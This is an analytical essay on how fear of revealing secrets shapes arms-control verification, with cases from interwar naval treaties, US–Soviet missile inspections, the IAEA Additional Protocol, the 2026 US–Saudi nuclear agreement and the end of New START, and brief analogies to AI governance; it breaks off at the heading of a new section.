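Saddam had reasons to refuse intrusive inspections besides the danger to his regime. He wanted to preserve his scientists' weapons expertise, and the penalties for old violations would have remained even if inspectors had learned nothing about his guards. Coe and Vaynman therefore go too far when they conclude that, without that danger, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections and there would have been no war in 2003.

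### British weakness and the naval treaties

Between the world wars, Britain feared that inspections would reveal shortages in its military supplies. France would not accept limits on land and air forces without inspections, mainly because of Germany. Inspections were feasible, since the Allies had supervised German disarmament after the First World War, and Britain and France both thought this had worked. But in 1932 the Admiralty warned the British cabinet that some stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only while other countries did not know.

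Britain had promised in the Locarno Treaty to help defend France against a German attack. Ministers worried that France would stop believing this promise if inspectors saw the "bareness of the cupboard", as the First Lord of the Admiralty put it. The United States similarly worried about what Japan might learn of American defences in the Philippines. These statements are good evidence of real fears because many come from private memoranda and cabinet discussions, where officials had less need to invent respectable excuses.

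The same governments did agree to limit warships in the Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, which capped the tonnage of battleships and other large vessels without providing for inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and looked quite different from a merchant ship, so governments could count them through spies and press reports. They might miss a small excess in tonnage, but the Admiralty considered that unimportant.

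Aircraft were harder to limit because factories could switch quickly from civil to military production, so American officials ruled out direct limits on military aircraft. The treaties held back the building of large warships until the mid-1930s, while competition in aircraft and armies continued.

### Missile talks with and without inspectors

A 1951 CIA study recommended limiting inspections to protect American secrets, although it found no other way to be sure of Soviet compliance. Negotiators faced the same choice between protecting secrets and verifying compliance in the 1980s over intermediate-range missiles, which were fairly small and sat on mobile launchers that could move at night, unseen by satellites.

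In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of missile-related sites "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, believing that inspectors would study the strengths and weaknesses of weapons the treaty allowed. American officials also had to consider that Soviet inspectors might learn about US stealth technology, radar and industrial processes under the same rule, and they eventually decided that the United States could not accept its own proposal.

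In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States proposed placing inspectors at only one production plant. A sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type, without revealing the design of permitted missiles. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but American officials judged that the arrangement would reveal enough. Soviet leaders changed their minds too. They concluded that their military's secrecy had more to do with bureaucratic excess and incompetence than with protecting the country, so inspections might embarrass the generals but would do little to weaken Soviet defences.

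The 1987 treaty eliminated these missiles. It also set a date for inspections to end, which Vaynman and Volpe describe as a way of limiting what inspectors could learn. The sensor does not fully explain the agreement, since the Soviet Union also had a new leader from 1985. But negotiators were still arguing over verification after they had settled what to limit, which suggests that verification was a real obstacle.

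The superpowers agreed to limit some other missiles without inspectors. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles with extensive on-site inspections, which the Soviet Union refused. By the SALT I agreement in 1972, the United States had stopped asking for inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites.

Vaynman and Volpe disagree, even though Vaynman is an author of both studies. They point out that American intelligence had already identified the main Soviet space-launch facilities by 1962. But the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for space flight and nuclear missiles, which made the two programmes hard to tell apart. By the late 1960s it was putting missiles in silos, while its space rockets grew larger and used well-known launch sites. In a 1971 estimate, American intelligence could easily distinguish the two programmes.

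American analysts still needed satellites to see the silos, but Vaynman and Volpe better explain why seeing the launch sites in 1962 was not enough. Their account also suggests that making permitted activity look different from forbidden activity is another way to reduce the need for inspectors.

### How technology affects the cost of inspection

Vaynman and Volpe use the term *distinguishability* for how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use of a technology. It depends on physical features, production methods, deployment patterns, and how quickly someone could convert a civilian version to military use. When distinguishability is low, inspectors need to look more closely.

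*Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It tends to rise as the technology becomes cheaper and gains more uses. When integration is high, inspectors are likely to see more that is unrelated to the rule they are checking. For example, a visit to a civilian drone factory might reveal commercial power systems and how many military drones the country could build in a war.

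Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 weapon technologies. Some changed category over time, giving 29 cases in all.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles from 1970. Technology creates few obstacles. | 16 cases, including warships and artillery. Agreements often rely on outside monitoring or restrict where inspectors go. |
| **Hard to distinguish** | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. Close inspection is often necessary but tolerable. | 5 cases, including cyber weapons and drones. Almost no agreements exist. |

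Nuclear inspections can be intrusive because nuclear plants are fairly isolated from the rest of a country's forces and industry. Vaynman and Volpe call the table's bottom-right combination the "dead zone". The only agreement they found there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

The coding involves judgement. For example, Vaynman and Volpe classify military aircraft as easy to distinguish from civil ones, although interwar governments worried about how quickly a civil plane could become a bomber.

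Three sets of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989, and they show how the dead zone affects negotiations. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in a ban, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove that they would not use it as a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections of space systems could reveal information that would "create an unacceptable risk".

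Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too, because outsiders would need access to a system's inner workings to identify its purpose, and because AI will be part of so many military and commercial products. They suggest regulating harmful behaviour instead of capabilities, although other states could then respond only after the damage was done. Their evidence about AI is indirect, because they left out technologies that merely improve other weapons and they describe AI as an enabling technology.

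A limit on all training runs above a certain size would avoid part of this difficulty, because inspectors would not have to tell military runs from civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman mention a comparable option for the interwar powers, a ban on making any mechanised vehicles, which might have been easier to check from outside but would have sacrificed the vehicles' civilian value. A limit on training runs would likewise restrict civilian developers, and it would not solve the problem of integration at data centres that serve many customers.

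### Pretexts and real costs

A government that plans to cheat can also claim to be protecting legitimate secrets. The most useful way to test that claim is to offer a check that hides those secrets. If the government still refuses when the check addresses all its stated worries, its explanation becomes less believable. Soviet acceptance of the missile-plant inspections is evidence that the earlier objection was at least partly sincere.

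This test can mislead because a cheat may accept a check that it knows how to evade, while an honest actor may refuse one because it distrusts the device or the people who operate it. Reports of antennas hidden in UNSCOM's equipment would give any government reason for such distrust. Joint trials may help. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) notes that joint American and Soviet experiments led both sides to new conclusions about their instruments' ability to monitor nuclear tests.

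An actor's choice of which sites to close is weaker evidence of its motive than it seems. Iraq blocked visits to palaces and security offices, as a regime afraid of a coup would. But its security service had also hidden the weapons, so a regime trying to conceal weapons would have blocked the same sites. Private records, such as the British papers and Iraqi recordings, distinguish the two motives better, but they usually become available too late to help negotiators.

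A demand for inspections can also be a pretext, because a government that does not want an agreement can ask for inspections it expects the other side to refuse. One way to test its sincerity is to ask whether it would accept the same inspections at home. Washington proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections but was not willing to accept them itself.

A different objection is that domestic politics is the main obstacle. Coe and Vaynman attribute this view to scholars including Nancy Gallagher (*The Politics of Verification*, 1999). They reply that domestic hawks would accept an agreement if monitoring were good enough to deter cheating, but the other side refuses such monitoring because it would reveal too much.

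The reply works for sceptics whom evidence could persuade, but it is less convincing for opponents who would raise their standards whenever monitoring improved. For example, better seismometers might not have satisfied the opponents of the 1963 test ban.

Stronger evidence comes from talks that the same governments held at about the same time. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT II missile agreement in June 1979, while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were making little progress. In 1987 they agreed to inspections for intermediate-range missiles, but another attempt to limit anti-satellite weapons failed over the next two years. The broad political climate was similar for each pair of talks, so the technology probably made a difference. The comparison is imperfect because the Reagan administration also wanted to develop missile defences in space and may have welcomed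 a reason to refuse limits.

Domestic politics can also create transparency costs. Inspections could have embarrassed Soviet officers, and Egel and Vaynman report that the leadership had earlier feared that openness to Western audiences would make people at home doubt the authority of the Soviet system. Such harms matter to decision-makers even if inspections do not weaken the country's defences. Hiding missile designs would not have protected the officers from embarrassment, but political leaders could overrule the officers. In an AI regime, negotiators would similarly need to find out which ministry or company expects harm before deciding whether to redesign the check or appeal to someone with more authority.

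## The Additional Protocol: who signs, who refuses, and what suppliers demand

Because nuclear safeguards come in two layers, a state's choices show fairly precisely where it stops accepting inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires every member without nuclear weapons to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access, is voluntary. A state that has a safeguards agreement but refuses the Protocol already lets inspectors in, so it must object either to something the Protocol adds or to accepting more than the treaty requires.

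### What the Protocol adds

Under a comprehensive agreement, a state declares its nuclear material and the plants that hold it. Inspectors check the declaration by measuring the material, sealing containers, installing cameras and comparing the results with the state's records. These checks work well for catching a state that removes uranium from a declared plant, but poorly for finding a plant it never declared. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington advocacy group, secret weapons work in Iraq and North Korea exposed this gap in the early 1990s. The Protocol followed in 1997.

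The IAEA could already ask for a "special inspection" at an undeclared place. In 1993 it asked to inspect two sites in North Korea, which refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. The agency has hardly ever made such a request, which comes close to a public accusation.

The Protocol makes wider access more routine. A state must describe its uranium mines, every building on its nuclear sites, its manufacture of specialised equipment such as centrifuge parts, its research on making nuclear fuel, and its plans for the next ten years. Much of this involves no nuclear material, so a comprehensive agreement does not cover it. Inspectors can visit with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. They can also ask to see undeclared places to resolve a question.

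At many of these places, inspectors may take environmental samples by wiping surfaces with a cloth. A few particles can show that someone enriched uranium in a room, and to what level. In principle, inspectors may also sample air, water and soil across a whole region, but only after the IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors has approved the procedures.

The Protocol increases what inspectors learn beyond whether a state is complying, so its drafters included managed access. This lets a state cover equipment, switch off screens or restrict inspectors' routes to protect commercial secrets and prevent the spread of bomb-making knowledge, provided inspectors can still credibly conclude that nothing is hidden. A state that refuses the Protocol therefore either doubts that managed access would protect it or has an objection that managed access cannot address.

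### How many states have joined

The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols*, a status list, shows 143 states with a Protocol in force at the end of 2024. A count of 137 for the same date excludes India and the five nuclear-armed states that the NPT recognises. By September 2026 the Arms Control Association counted 144 states, plus Euratom, the European nuclear body, which is a party in its own right. The IAEA Board approved a Protocol for Somalia in June 2025, according to an IAEA statement published by UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, but approval comes before signature and entry into force.

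The dates on the IAEA's list show when states joined.

| End of year | States with a Protocol in force |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 11 |
| 2005 | 59 |
| 2010 | 102 |
| 2015 | 125 |
| 2020 | 136 |
| 2024 | 143 |

(The United Kingdom appears only from 2020, when a new Protocol replaced the one it had through Euratom.)

Growth in membership has nearly stopped, and the number of members overstates how much disclosure the Protocol has produced, because many of them have almost nothing to disclose. The Holy See signed its Protocol and brought it into force on the same day in 1998, and Palau did the same in 2005. The membership of such states is little evidence that the Protocol imposes only a light burden.

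The membership of states with large nuclear industries is better evidence. Japan joined in 1999, Canada in 2000, and Germany and South Korea in 2004. In 1967 West German officials had worried that inspectors would steal industrial secrets, yet a united Germany accepted a much more intrusive system. Concern about commercial secrecy alone evidently need not keep out a state with an advanced industry. South Africa, Libya and Iraq, which had all once had weapons programmes, brought Protocols into force in 2002, 2006 and 2012 respectively. Such states can benefit from inspectors who can look beyond their declared plants, because other states are less likely to trust their assurances.

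A state may also lack an Additional Protocol in force because of delay. The United States signed in 1998 but did not bring its Protocol into force until 2009. Twelve states had signed by the end of 2024 but had yet to do so, including Malaysia, Belarus and Tunisia, which all signed in 2005. Small states may lack the staff to prepare the declarations. Brazil, Argentina, Egypt and Saudi Arabia have not signed, and all four have or plan a nuclear programme of some size.

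### Brazil and Argentina

Brazil's best-known dispute with inspectors concerned a plant at Resende, where a state-owned company was preparing to enrich uranium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from 0.7 per cent in natural uranium to about 5 per cent for power-station fuel or about 90 per cent for bombs. The plant does this with fast-spinning tubes called centrifuges. When IAEA inspectors visited in early 2004, panels hid the centrifuges from view.

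Brazil said its navy had developed the centrifuges and that it was protecting the design from industrial spies. It offered to let inspectors measure the uranium going in and coming out. The agency's problem was that an extra pipe behind the panels could carry off material before anyone measured it.

Brazil and the IAEA agreed on inspection terms late in 2004. Inspectors could see the pipes, valves and connections around the centrifuges, but panels would hide the centrifuges themselves. This worked because inspectors needed to rule out hidden pipes, which they could do without seeing the design Brazil wanted to protect. Two American analysts, Liz Palmer and Gary Milhollin, suspected at the time that Brazil wanted to conceal where the design had come from, possibly the European company Urenco. If they were right, Brazil feared legal trouble more than imitation, but the panels would have protected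 it from either.

The Resende dispute arose under the comprehensive agreement, and settling it did not bring Brazil into the Protocol. The Protocol would cover the workshops that make centrifuges as well as the plant that uses them. Centrifuge designs are harder to hide in a workshop where people are building the machines than in a plant where panels can screen the finished ones.

Brazil is also developing a reactor for a nuclear-powered submarine. A comprehensive agreement lets a state take uranium out of ordinary inspection while it is in a naval reactor, under arrangements that Brazil and the IAEA have been discussing since 2022. The submarine alone does not explain Brazil's refusal, because Australia also plans to have nuclear-powered submarines and was the first country with a Protocol in force. But Australia expects sealed reactors from its allies and has no enrichment technology of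 its own to protect, while Brazil makes its own centrifuges and wants to make its own naval fuel.

Brazil also objects on grounds of equality. Its 2008 defence strategy rules out accepting further restrictions under the NPT until the nuclear powers make progress on disarmament. Those powers have Protocols, but only for civil activities, and the American version lets Washington exclude anything of direct national security significance. Better panels would not resolve this objection. Brazil has made both arguments for years, so it is hard to tell whether a perfect method of protecting its centrifuges would change its position.

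Argentina probably refuses largely because Brazil does. In 1991 the two former rivals set up a joint agency through which inspectors from each country check the other's plants, and both are parties to a single safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Argentina has less to hide than Brazil, but it would find it awkward to accept a new level of inspection alone. If this explanation is correct, Brazil's transparency cost keeps both countries out of the Protocol.

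### Egypt and Saudi Arabia

Egypt mainly argues that the obligations are unequal. Egyptian governments have long said that they will not accept more inspection duties while Israel stays outside the NPT, and they point out that the Protocol is voluntary. Egypt may also want to avoid more questions about gaps in its records. In 2005 the IAEA reported that Egypt had failed to declare some nuclear material and past experiments, most of them small. Refusing the Protocol has done Egypt little harm, since Russia is building four power reactors there without requiring it.

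Saudi Arabia was slow to accept even ordinary safeguards. Until recently it had a *small quantities protocol*, which suspends most inspections for a state with little or no nuclear material. It resisted repeated IAEA requests to update the protocol, even while an Argentine company was building it a research reactor. According to the IAEA statement published by UNIDIR, Saudi Arabia gave up the protocol effective 31 December 2024, so ordinary safeguards now apply in full.

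Saudi leaders have linked their nuclear choices to Iran. In 2018 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said that if Iran developed a bomb, "we will follow suit as soon as possible". In 2022 the Saudi foreign minister said that if Iran got a working weapon, "all bets are off". The Arms Control Association finds no evidence that Saudi Arabia has broken its NPT obligations. It also says the US government's assessment of Saudi Arabia does not adequately explain why the kingdom refuses the Protocol.

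One possible reason is that Saudi Arabia wants its rivals to be unsure, like the state in Baliga and Sjöström's model. Its threat to match Iran is more alarming if nobody can confirm that it has no secret preparations. Managed access would not overcome this motive, because the Protocol exists to provide that confirmation. Saudi Arabia may also just want to keep its options open, or to avoid making a concession without getting something in return. Outsiders cannot easily tell these motives apart.

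### Iran and the inspection of bombed sites

Iran has accepted and dropped the Protocol twice. It signed in December 2003 and applied the terms without ratifying them, then stopped in early 2006 when the IAEA Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council. It began again on 16 January 2016 under the 2015 nuclear deal, which gave it relief from sanctions. Donald Trump withdrew the United States from that deal in 2018, and sanctions returned. Iran was complying with the deal when he withdrew, according to the Arms Control Association. Iran has not applied the Protocol since 23 February 2021, according to the IAEA's list.

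The sequence suggests that Iran offered disclosure in exchange for sanctions relief and withdrew it some time after the relief ended. Fear may also have contributed, since the Iranian parliament ordered the reduction in access in December 2020, days after assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a scientist whom Western governments linked to past weapons work.

Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. By November, inspectors had returned to many of the plants that the attacks had not hit but had not regained full access, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Board (IAEA (2025)). Iran's envoy, Reza Najafi, blamed the situation on the attacks (Najafi (2025)).

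Fighting and the dispute over access both resumed in 2026. In June the United States asked the Board to demand that Iran explain what had happened to the bombed sites and the enriched uranium stored there. Within hours of an exchange of strikes between the United States and Iran, the Board passed a resolution telling Iran to declare its remaining stocks and let inspectors verify them, according to Arab News' *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks* (2026). On 9 September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council (Arab News' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026)). Iranian officials replied that this would help bring about the "ultimate collapse" of the non-proliferation regime, according to state broadcaster PressTV's *Iran slams IAEA resolution, warns it facilitates ‘ultimate collapse’ of non-proliferation regime* (2026).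 Iran's refusal to account for its uranium goes beyond the Protocol, because a comprehensive agreement already requires a state to do so.

Iranian officials have also accused the IAEA of leaking secrets to the country's enemies. In September 2012 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Fereydoon Abbasi-Davani, told the IAEA's annual conference that saboteurs might have infiltrated the agency. He said inspectors had asked for a surprise visit to the Fordow enrichment plant just after explosions cut its power lines. Iranian media made a similar charge in June 2025, citing documents they said Iran had taken from Israel.

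No public evidence independent of Iran shows that inspectors gave Israel or the United States information for an attack. The main targets in 2025 were already well known. An Iranian opposition group had exposed the Natanz enrichment plant in 2002, and Western leaders had announced Fordow's existence in 2009. The United States used information from UNSCOM in Iraq, so such abuse is possible, but that case is not evidence about the IAEA in Iran.

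Iran would have reason to worry even if every inspector were honest. The IAEA reports its findings to its member governments, including the United States, which sits on its Board and has bombed the places where Iran used to keep its uranium. If Iran truthfully disclosed where the surviving uranium is, the IAEA's normal reporting would give the United States that location. Although confidentiality rules can protect the design of a centrifuge, they cannot easily hide the location of material that the Board wants inspectors to find.

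Iran's reluctance began well before the bombing. Inspectors had been asking since 2019 about traces of uranium at sites Iran had not declared, and had not received answers they considered credible. Fear of attack may explain why Iran hides its surviving stocks, but not why it left those earlier questions unresolved.

More pressure has tended to produce less disclosure. Iran has usually responded to critical resolutions by expanding its nuclear work or reducing cooperation, according to Arab News' *US draft resolution at IAEA demands Iran open up on sites* (2026). In June 2022, it removed 27 IAEA cameras after a vote against it. To reverse this pattern, the states pressing Iran would need to offer a benefit that Iran expects to last and a believable promise not to attack what inspectors find. In November 2026, the IAEA said it was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan,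 according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*.

### Disclosure as the price of supply

Exporting countries can offer reactors, fuel and technology on condition that the buyer accepts the Protocol. Most of them coordinate through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 48 members follow common guidelines that are not legally binding. Since 1992 the group has expected states without nuclear weapons to have comprehensive safeguards if they want to buy reactors. In 2011 it added a condition for enrichment and *reprocessing* (separating plutonium from used fuel), which are more dangerous technologies. Suppliers should export these only to a state that has a Protocol in force or, until it does, a suitable regional accounting arrangement.

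That exception closely fits Brazil and Argentina. Both belong to the group, which decides by consensus, so either could have blocked a stricter rule. Countries that refuse a disclosure condition can weaken it if they also help to write it.

Section 123 of the U.S. Atomic Energy Act sets the terms for major nuclear exports through what are known as 123 agreements. The law does not require the Protocol, but since 2020 a president who wants an agreement without it has had to justify this to Congress.

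The United Arab Emirates, the usual example of successful supplier pressure, is weaker evidence of leverage than it looks, because the American condition confirmed a choice the country had already made. In 2008 it announced that it would adopt the Protocol and forgo enrichment and reprocessing. Its leaders wanted reactors quickly and expected openness to reassure suppliers. It signed the Protocol in April 2009 and brought it into force in December 2010. In its 123 agreement with the United States, also in 2009, it gave up enrichment and reprocessing, terms that became known as the "gold standard".

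India had a stronger position. It has nuclear weapons and has never joined the NPT, yet the United States negotiated a nuclear agreement with it in 2006, and two years later the suppliers' group exempted it from the usual requirement for comprehensive safeguards. India did accept a Protocol, which entered into force in 2014, but it mainly covers export reporting and gives inspectors no general right to look for undeclared activity. India and Japan count equally in the IAEA's total, though they disclose very different amounts. American firms gained little from the concession. According to the Arms Control Association, none has sold India a reactor since the deal was completed in 2008.

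### The US–Saudi agreement of 2026

American and Saudi officials negotiated for more than a decade, and earlier attempts stalled because Saudi Arabia would not accept the Protocol or give up enrichment. In July 2026, the two countries' energy ministers signed a 123 agreement that requires neither. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) describes it as the foundation for a partnership worth billions of dollars over several decades.

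A separate bilateral safeguards agreement replaces the Protocol. IAEA inspectors would inspect only "covered sites", where Saudi Arabia and the United States work together. Saudi Arabia would have to list these sites, describe what happens in each building, report imports from the United States and submit a ten-year plan for its nuclear fuel activities. The first reports would be due within 180 days, with updates every year. The table compares the three levels of inspection, based mainly on the Arms Control Association's reading of the texts.

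| What inspectors want to see | Comprehensive agreement | Additional Protocol | US–Saudi substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any building on a nuclear site, at short notice | Limited | Yes, with 24 or 2 hours' notice | Yes, with the same notice, but only on covered sites |
| Centrifuge research that uses no nuclear material | No | Yes | Not at Saudi Arabia's own research sites |
| Uranium mines and mills | No | Yes | Not if Saudi Arabia runs them alone |
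| A suspected undeclared site | Only through a special inspection | Yes, to resolve a question | No new right of access; the parties consult the IAEA |
| Environmental samples | Where inspectors already have access | At specific places, and across regions if the Board approves | At specific places on covered sites |

The substitute would help the IAEA notice if material went missing from a plant built with American help. It would add little if Saudi Arabia built a secret plant, which is the problem that led to the Protocol. All enrichment under the American agreement must take place on a covered site, but a plant that Saudi Arabia later built alone or with another supplier could fall outside the arrangement.

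The panels at Resende also limited what inspectors could see, but Brazil left the pipes they needed to check visible. The Saudi arrangement leaves out whole places where a violation could happen. Both lower the transparency cost, but only the Brazilian one still gives inspectors most of what they need to know.

Grossi told reporters in November that the result was "very satisfactory" for "the specific agreement we have". He acknowledged that the Protocol gives more access and hoped that Saudi Arabia might adopt it later. The Jerusalem Post reports that he is running for UN secretary-general and needs the support or acquiescence of the United States, among others. This is a reason for caution about his praise, but he is right that, for the covered sites, the new terms are better than a comprehensive agreement alone.

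Richard Nephew, an American sanctions and non-proliferation specialist, gives a more detailed defence in *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought* (2026). He treats American control and limits on technology as the main safeguards, with inspection as one part. Any enrichment would have to wait for a two-year joint study that considers the risk of proliferation. It would then be capped at 5 per cent unless Washington agreed to more after another study, and American entities could not share information about how enrichment works. Because the projects would need American consent throughout, Washington would in effect have a veto over them. Nephew still sees problems with Saudi cheating and with the precedent the deal would set.

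Critics doubt that this kind of control would last. In a brief of 30 November 2026 urging senators to reject the deal, the Arms Control Association warns that Riyadh could learn about enrichment from the joint work or nationalise an American-run plant. It cites reporting on a confidential side letter under which Saudi Arabia could turn to foreign companies that offer better terms. It also notes that Trump told the IAEA in 2020 that all countries should adopt the Protocol. The White House has responded that the deal is for civilian purposes only and will help American industry.

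Trump sent the agreement to Congress on 24 August, starting a review of 90 days of continuous session. The agreement takes effect unless Congress passes a resolution against it, which the president can veto. Senators Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey introduced one on 15 October (Office of Senator Jeff Merkley's *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026)). At the start of December they expected a vote within days, but a majority in both chambers was unlikely, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune's *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026). AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, predicts that the agreement will enter into force later in December.

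The deal still faces other obstacles. Democrats take control of Congress in January, and the two senators have promised to keep trying to stop the deal or add restrictions. The IAEA's Board has received the bilateral safeguards text and must approve it before any joint nuclear activity can begin. Trump has also said the deal depends on Saudi Arabia recognising Israel, a condition that is not in the agreement.

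### When suppliers have leverage

A buyer compares a supplier's offer with the next best one. Let V be the value of the offer that requires disclosure, R the value of the best offer that does not, and T the transparency cost. The buyer accepts the condition only if

**V − T ≥ R**

or, put differently, if T is no greater than V − R. Suppose a state values American reactors at 10, Russian ones at 8 and secrecy at 3. It will refuse the American terms, because 10 − 3 is less than 8, even though the American offer with disclosure is far better than no reactor at all. If Russia demanded the same disclosure, the Russian offer would be worth only 5, and the state would accept the American terms.

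How much disclosure a supplier can demand depends less on how badly the buyer wants a reactor than on how much better the supplier's terms are than its rivals'. Saudi Arabia has asked for bids from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies for its first two power reactors. The Nuclear Suppliers Group does not require the Protocol for reactor sales, so a buyer can look for a supplier that does not require it either, as Egypt did. The United States has somewhat more influence than the list of bidders suggests, because the South Korean design uses American technology. Sellers of advanced AI chips can likewise demand more disclosure when their rivals offer worse terms.

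The group's 2011 condition does apply to enrichment, and neither Russia nor China has supplied the technology to Saudi Arabia despite working with it on other nuclear projects. The Arms Control Association also suggests a commercial reason for this, since a company such as Russia's Rosatom prefers to sell fuel for the life of a reactor, and a customer that makes its own fuel needs less of it. R was therefore low for enrichment, and Washington could have demanded a great deal. Yet it did not require the Protocol for a possible enrichment plant or for reactors, and the enrichment concession is the hardest part of the agreement to justify by pointing to rival suppliers.

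A supplier in a strong position can still choose not to use it. The agreement provides for reactors designed by the American company Westinghouse, costing tens of billions of dollars, so refusing a deal would have been expensive for the seller too. The decade of stalemate had kept American enrichment technology out of the kingdom, but it had given Washington neither the Protocol nor a sale. Officials who valued exports more than their predecessors would see that record as a failure.

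Leverage also depends on timing. A supplier can withhold a reactor before delivery, but afterwards it can only threaten to cut off fuel, parts and servicing. Suppliers could not use such threats against Brazil over enrichment because it had built its own centrifuges.

An exemption for one buyer also changes what others will accept. In its 2009 agreement with the Emirates, the United States promised not to give any other Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons more favourable terms, so Abu Dhabi has grounds to ask for the right to enrich. The Arms Control Association expects Iran to resist pausing enrichment and returning to the Protocol if Saudi Arabia does not have to meet similar standards. Other exporters could cite the American exception to justify their own, and each new exception would give the next buyer a better alternative to disclosure.

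## Arms control data exchanges: who reports and who stops

A nuclear supplier can offer a reactor in return for disclosure, but rival nuclear powers have little to sell each other, so in their arms treaties they have mostly traded data for data. Either side can end such an exchange by stopping its reports. The last exchange between the United States and Russia began in 2011, broke down in 2023 and ended in February 2026.

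### How the New START exchange worked

New START, formally the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2010), limited each country to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, with no more than 1,550 warheads counted on them. Satellites could count missile silos and submarines but not the warheads on each missile, so each country had to report that number itself.

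Every March and September, each government sent the other a database of the numbers, locations and technical characteristics of its weapons. It gave the total number of warheads, the totals on land-based and submarine-based missiles, and the number at each base. Each missile also had a unique identifier, usually its factory serial number, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*. A missile found away from its listed location was evidence of a violation.

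Between these updates, the two sides notified each other of changes, such as a missile going into storage or a bomber spending more than 24 hours abroad. By 7 April 2022 they had exchanged 23,609 notifications (Arms Control Association, *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War*), or about six a day since the treaty took effect.

Inspectors could make 18 short-notice visits a year, ten of them to bases with missiles or bombers in service. At a missile base, the hosts first listed how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads, so the inspectors learned the number without seeing the design.

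A few random checks can make lying risky. If one missile in ten carries more warheads than its owner admits, one check has a 10 per cent chance of finding such a missile, and ten checks have a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

The START treaty of 1991 assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile and multiplied that by the number of launchers. This is simpler to check than a count of actual warheads, but it overstates a force that carries fewer than the rule assumes. An AI agreement could likewise assume that every declared chip runs at full capacity. Inspectors would then have fewer questions about workloads, but owners of idle chips would have more computing counted against them than they use.

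Most of the New START data stayed between the two governments. Each could publish its own figures, and either could publish the main totals for both, but releasing coordinates, serial numbers or site diagrams required joint consent. For telemetry, the radio data that a missile transmits during a test flight, the two sides had to agree each year on how many launches to share data from, with each sharing the same number. These rules kept secrets from the public and other countries, but each side still learned the other's locations, because the exchange existed to provide them.

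General Kevin Chilton, who commanded US nuclear forces, told Congress in 2010 that without the New START treaty with Russia, "we have no insight into what they're doing", according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*.

### How the exchange ended

The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic but kept exchanging data, even after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The United States said it was ready to host Russian inspectors again from June 2022. In August Russia refused an American inspection, according to the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023). In December Ukrainian drones struck Engels, one of Russia's main bomber bases.

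President Vladimir Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. He said the West wanted to defeat Russia and "climb all over our nuclear facilities", and he accused NATO of complicity in Ukrainian attempts to strike Russian bases (CNN, 2023). A week later, Russia stopped sending data and notifications.

The Russian Foreign Ministry gave a longer list of reasons:

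- Ukraine had attacked bases covered by the treaty with American technical and intelligence help, so it was "utterly cynical" of Washington to ask for access to them.
- Western restrictions had made it harder for Russian inspectors to work in the United States, so inspections were no longer equal.
- Washington had removed more than 100 weapons from the count without letting Russia verify their conversion properly.
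- The United States was expanding its missile defences, and the treaty left out the nuclear forces of Britain and France.

The State Department disputed the complaint about access. It said Russia had given no notice since February 2020 of any plan to send an inspection team.

The United States responded in stages. It withheld its database in March 2023, and in June it began withholding notifications and telemetry and revoked Russian inspectors' visas. But it published its main totals in May, and both governments continued to announce missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

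Russia promised to stay within the treaty's limits, but the United States could no longer fully verify that it did. Russia's last update, for September 2022, listed 1,549 warheads, one below the maximum. In the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), officials had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024, but thought it might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number at times. They acknowledged that inspections and data would not have removed all doubt. Losing the data exchange therefore mattered most for detecting small violations, because American intelligence could still rule out large ones with high confidence.

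In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits informally for another year. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a formal American reply (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). President Trump said he wanted a better treaty. Six days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would respect the limits for as long as the United States did.

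### Did transparency costs drive Russia out?

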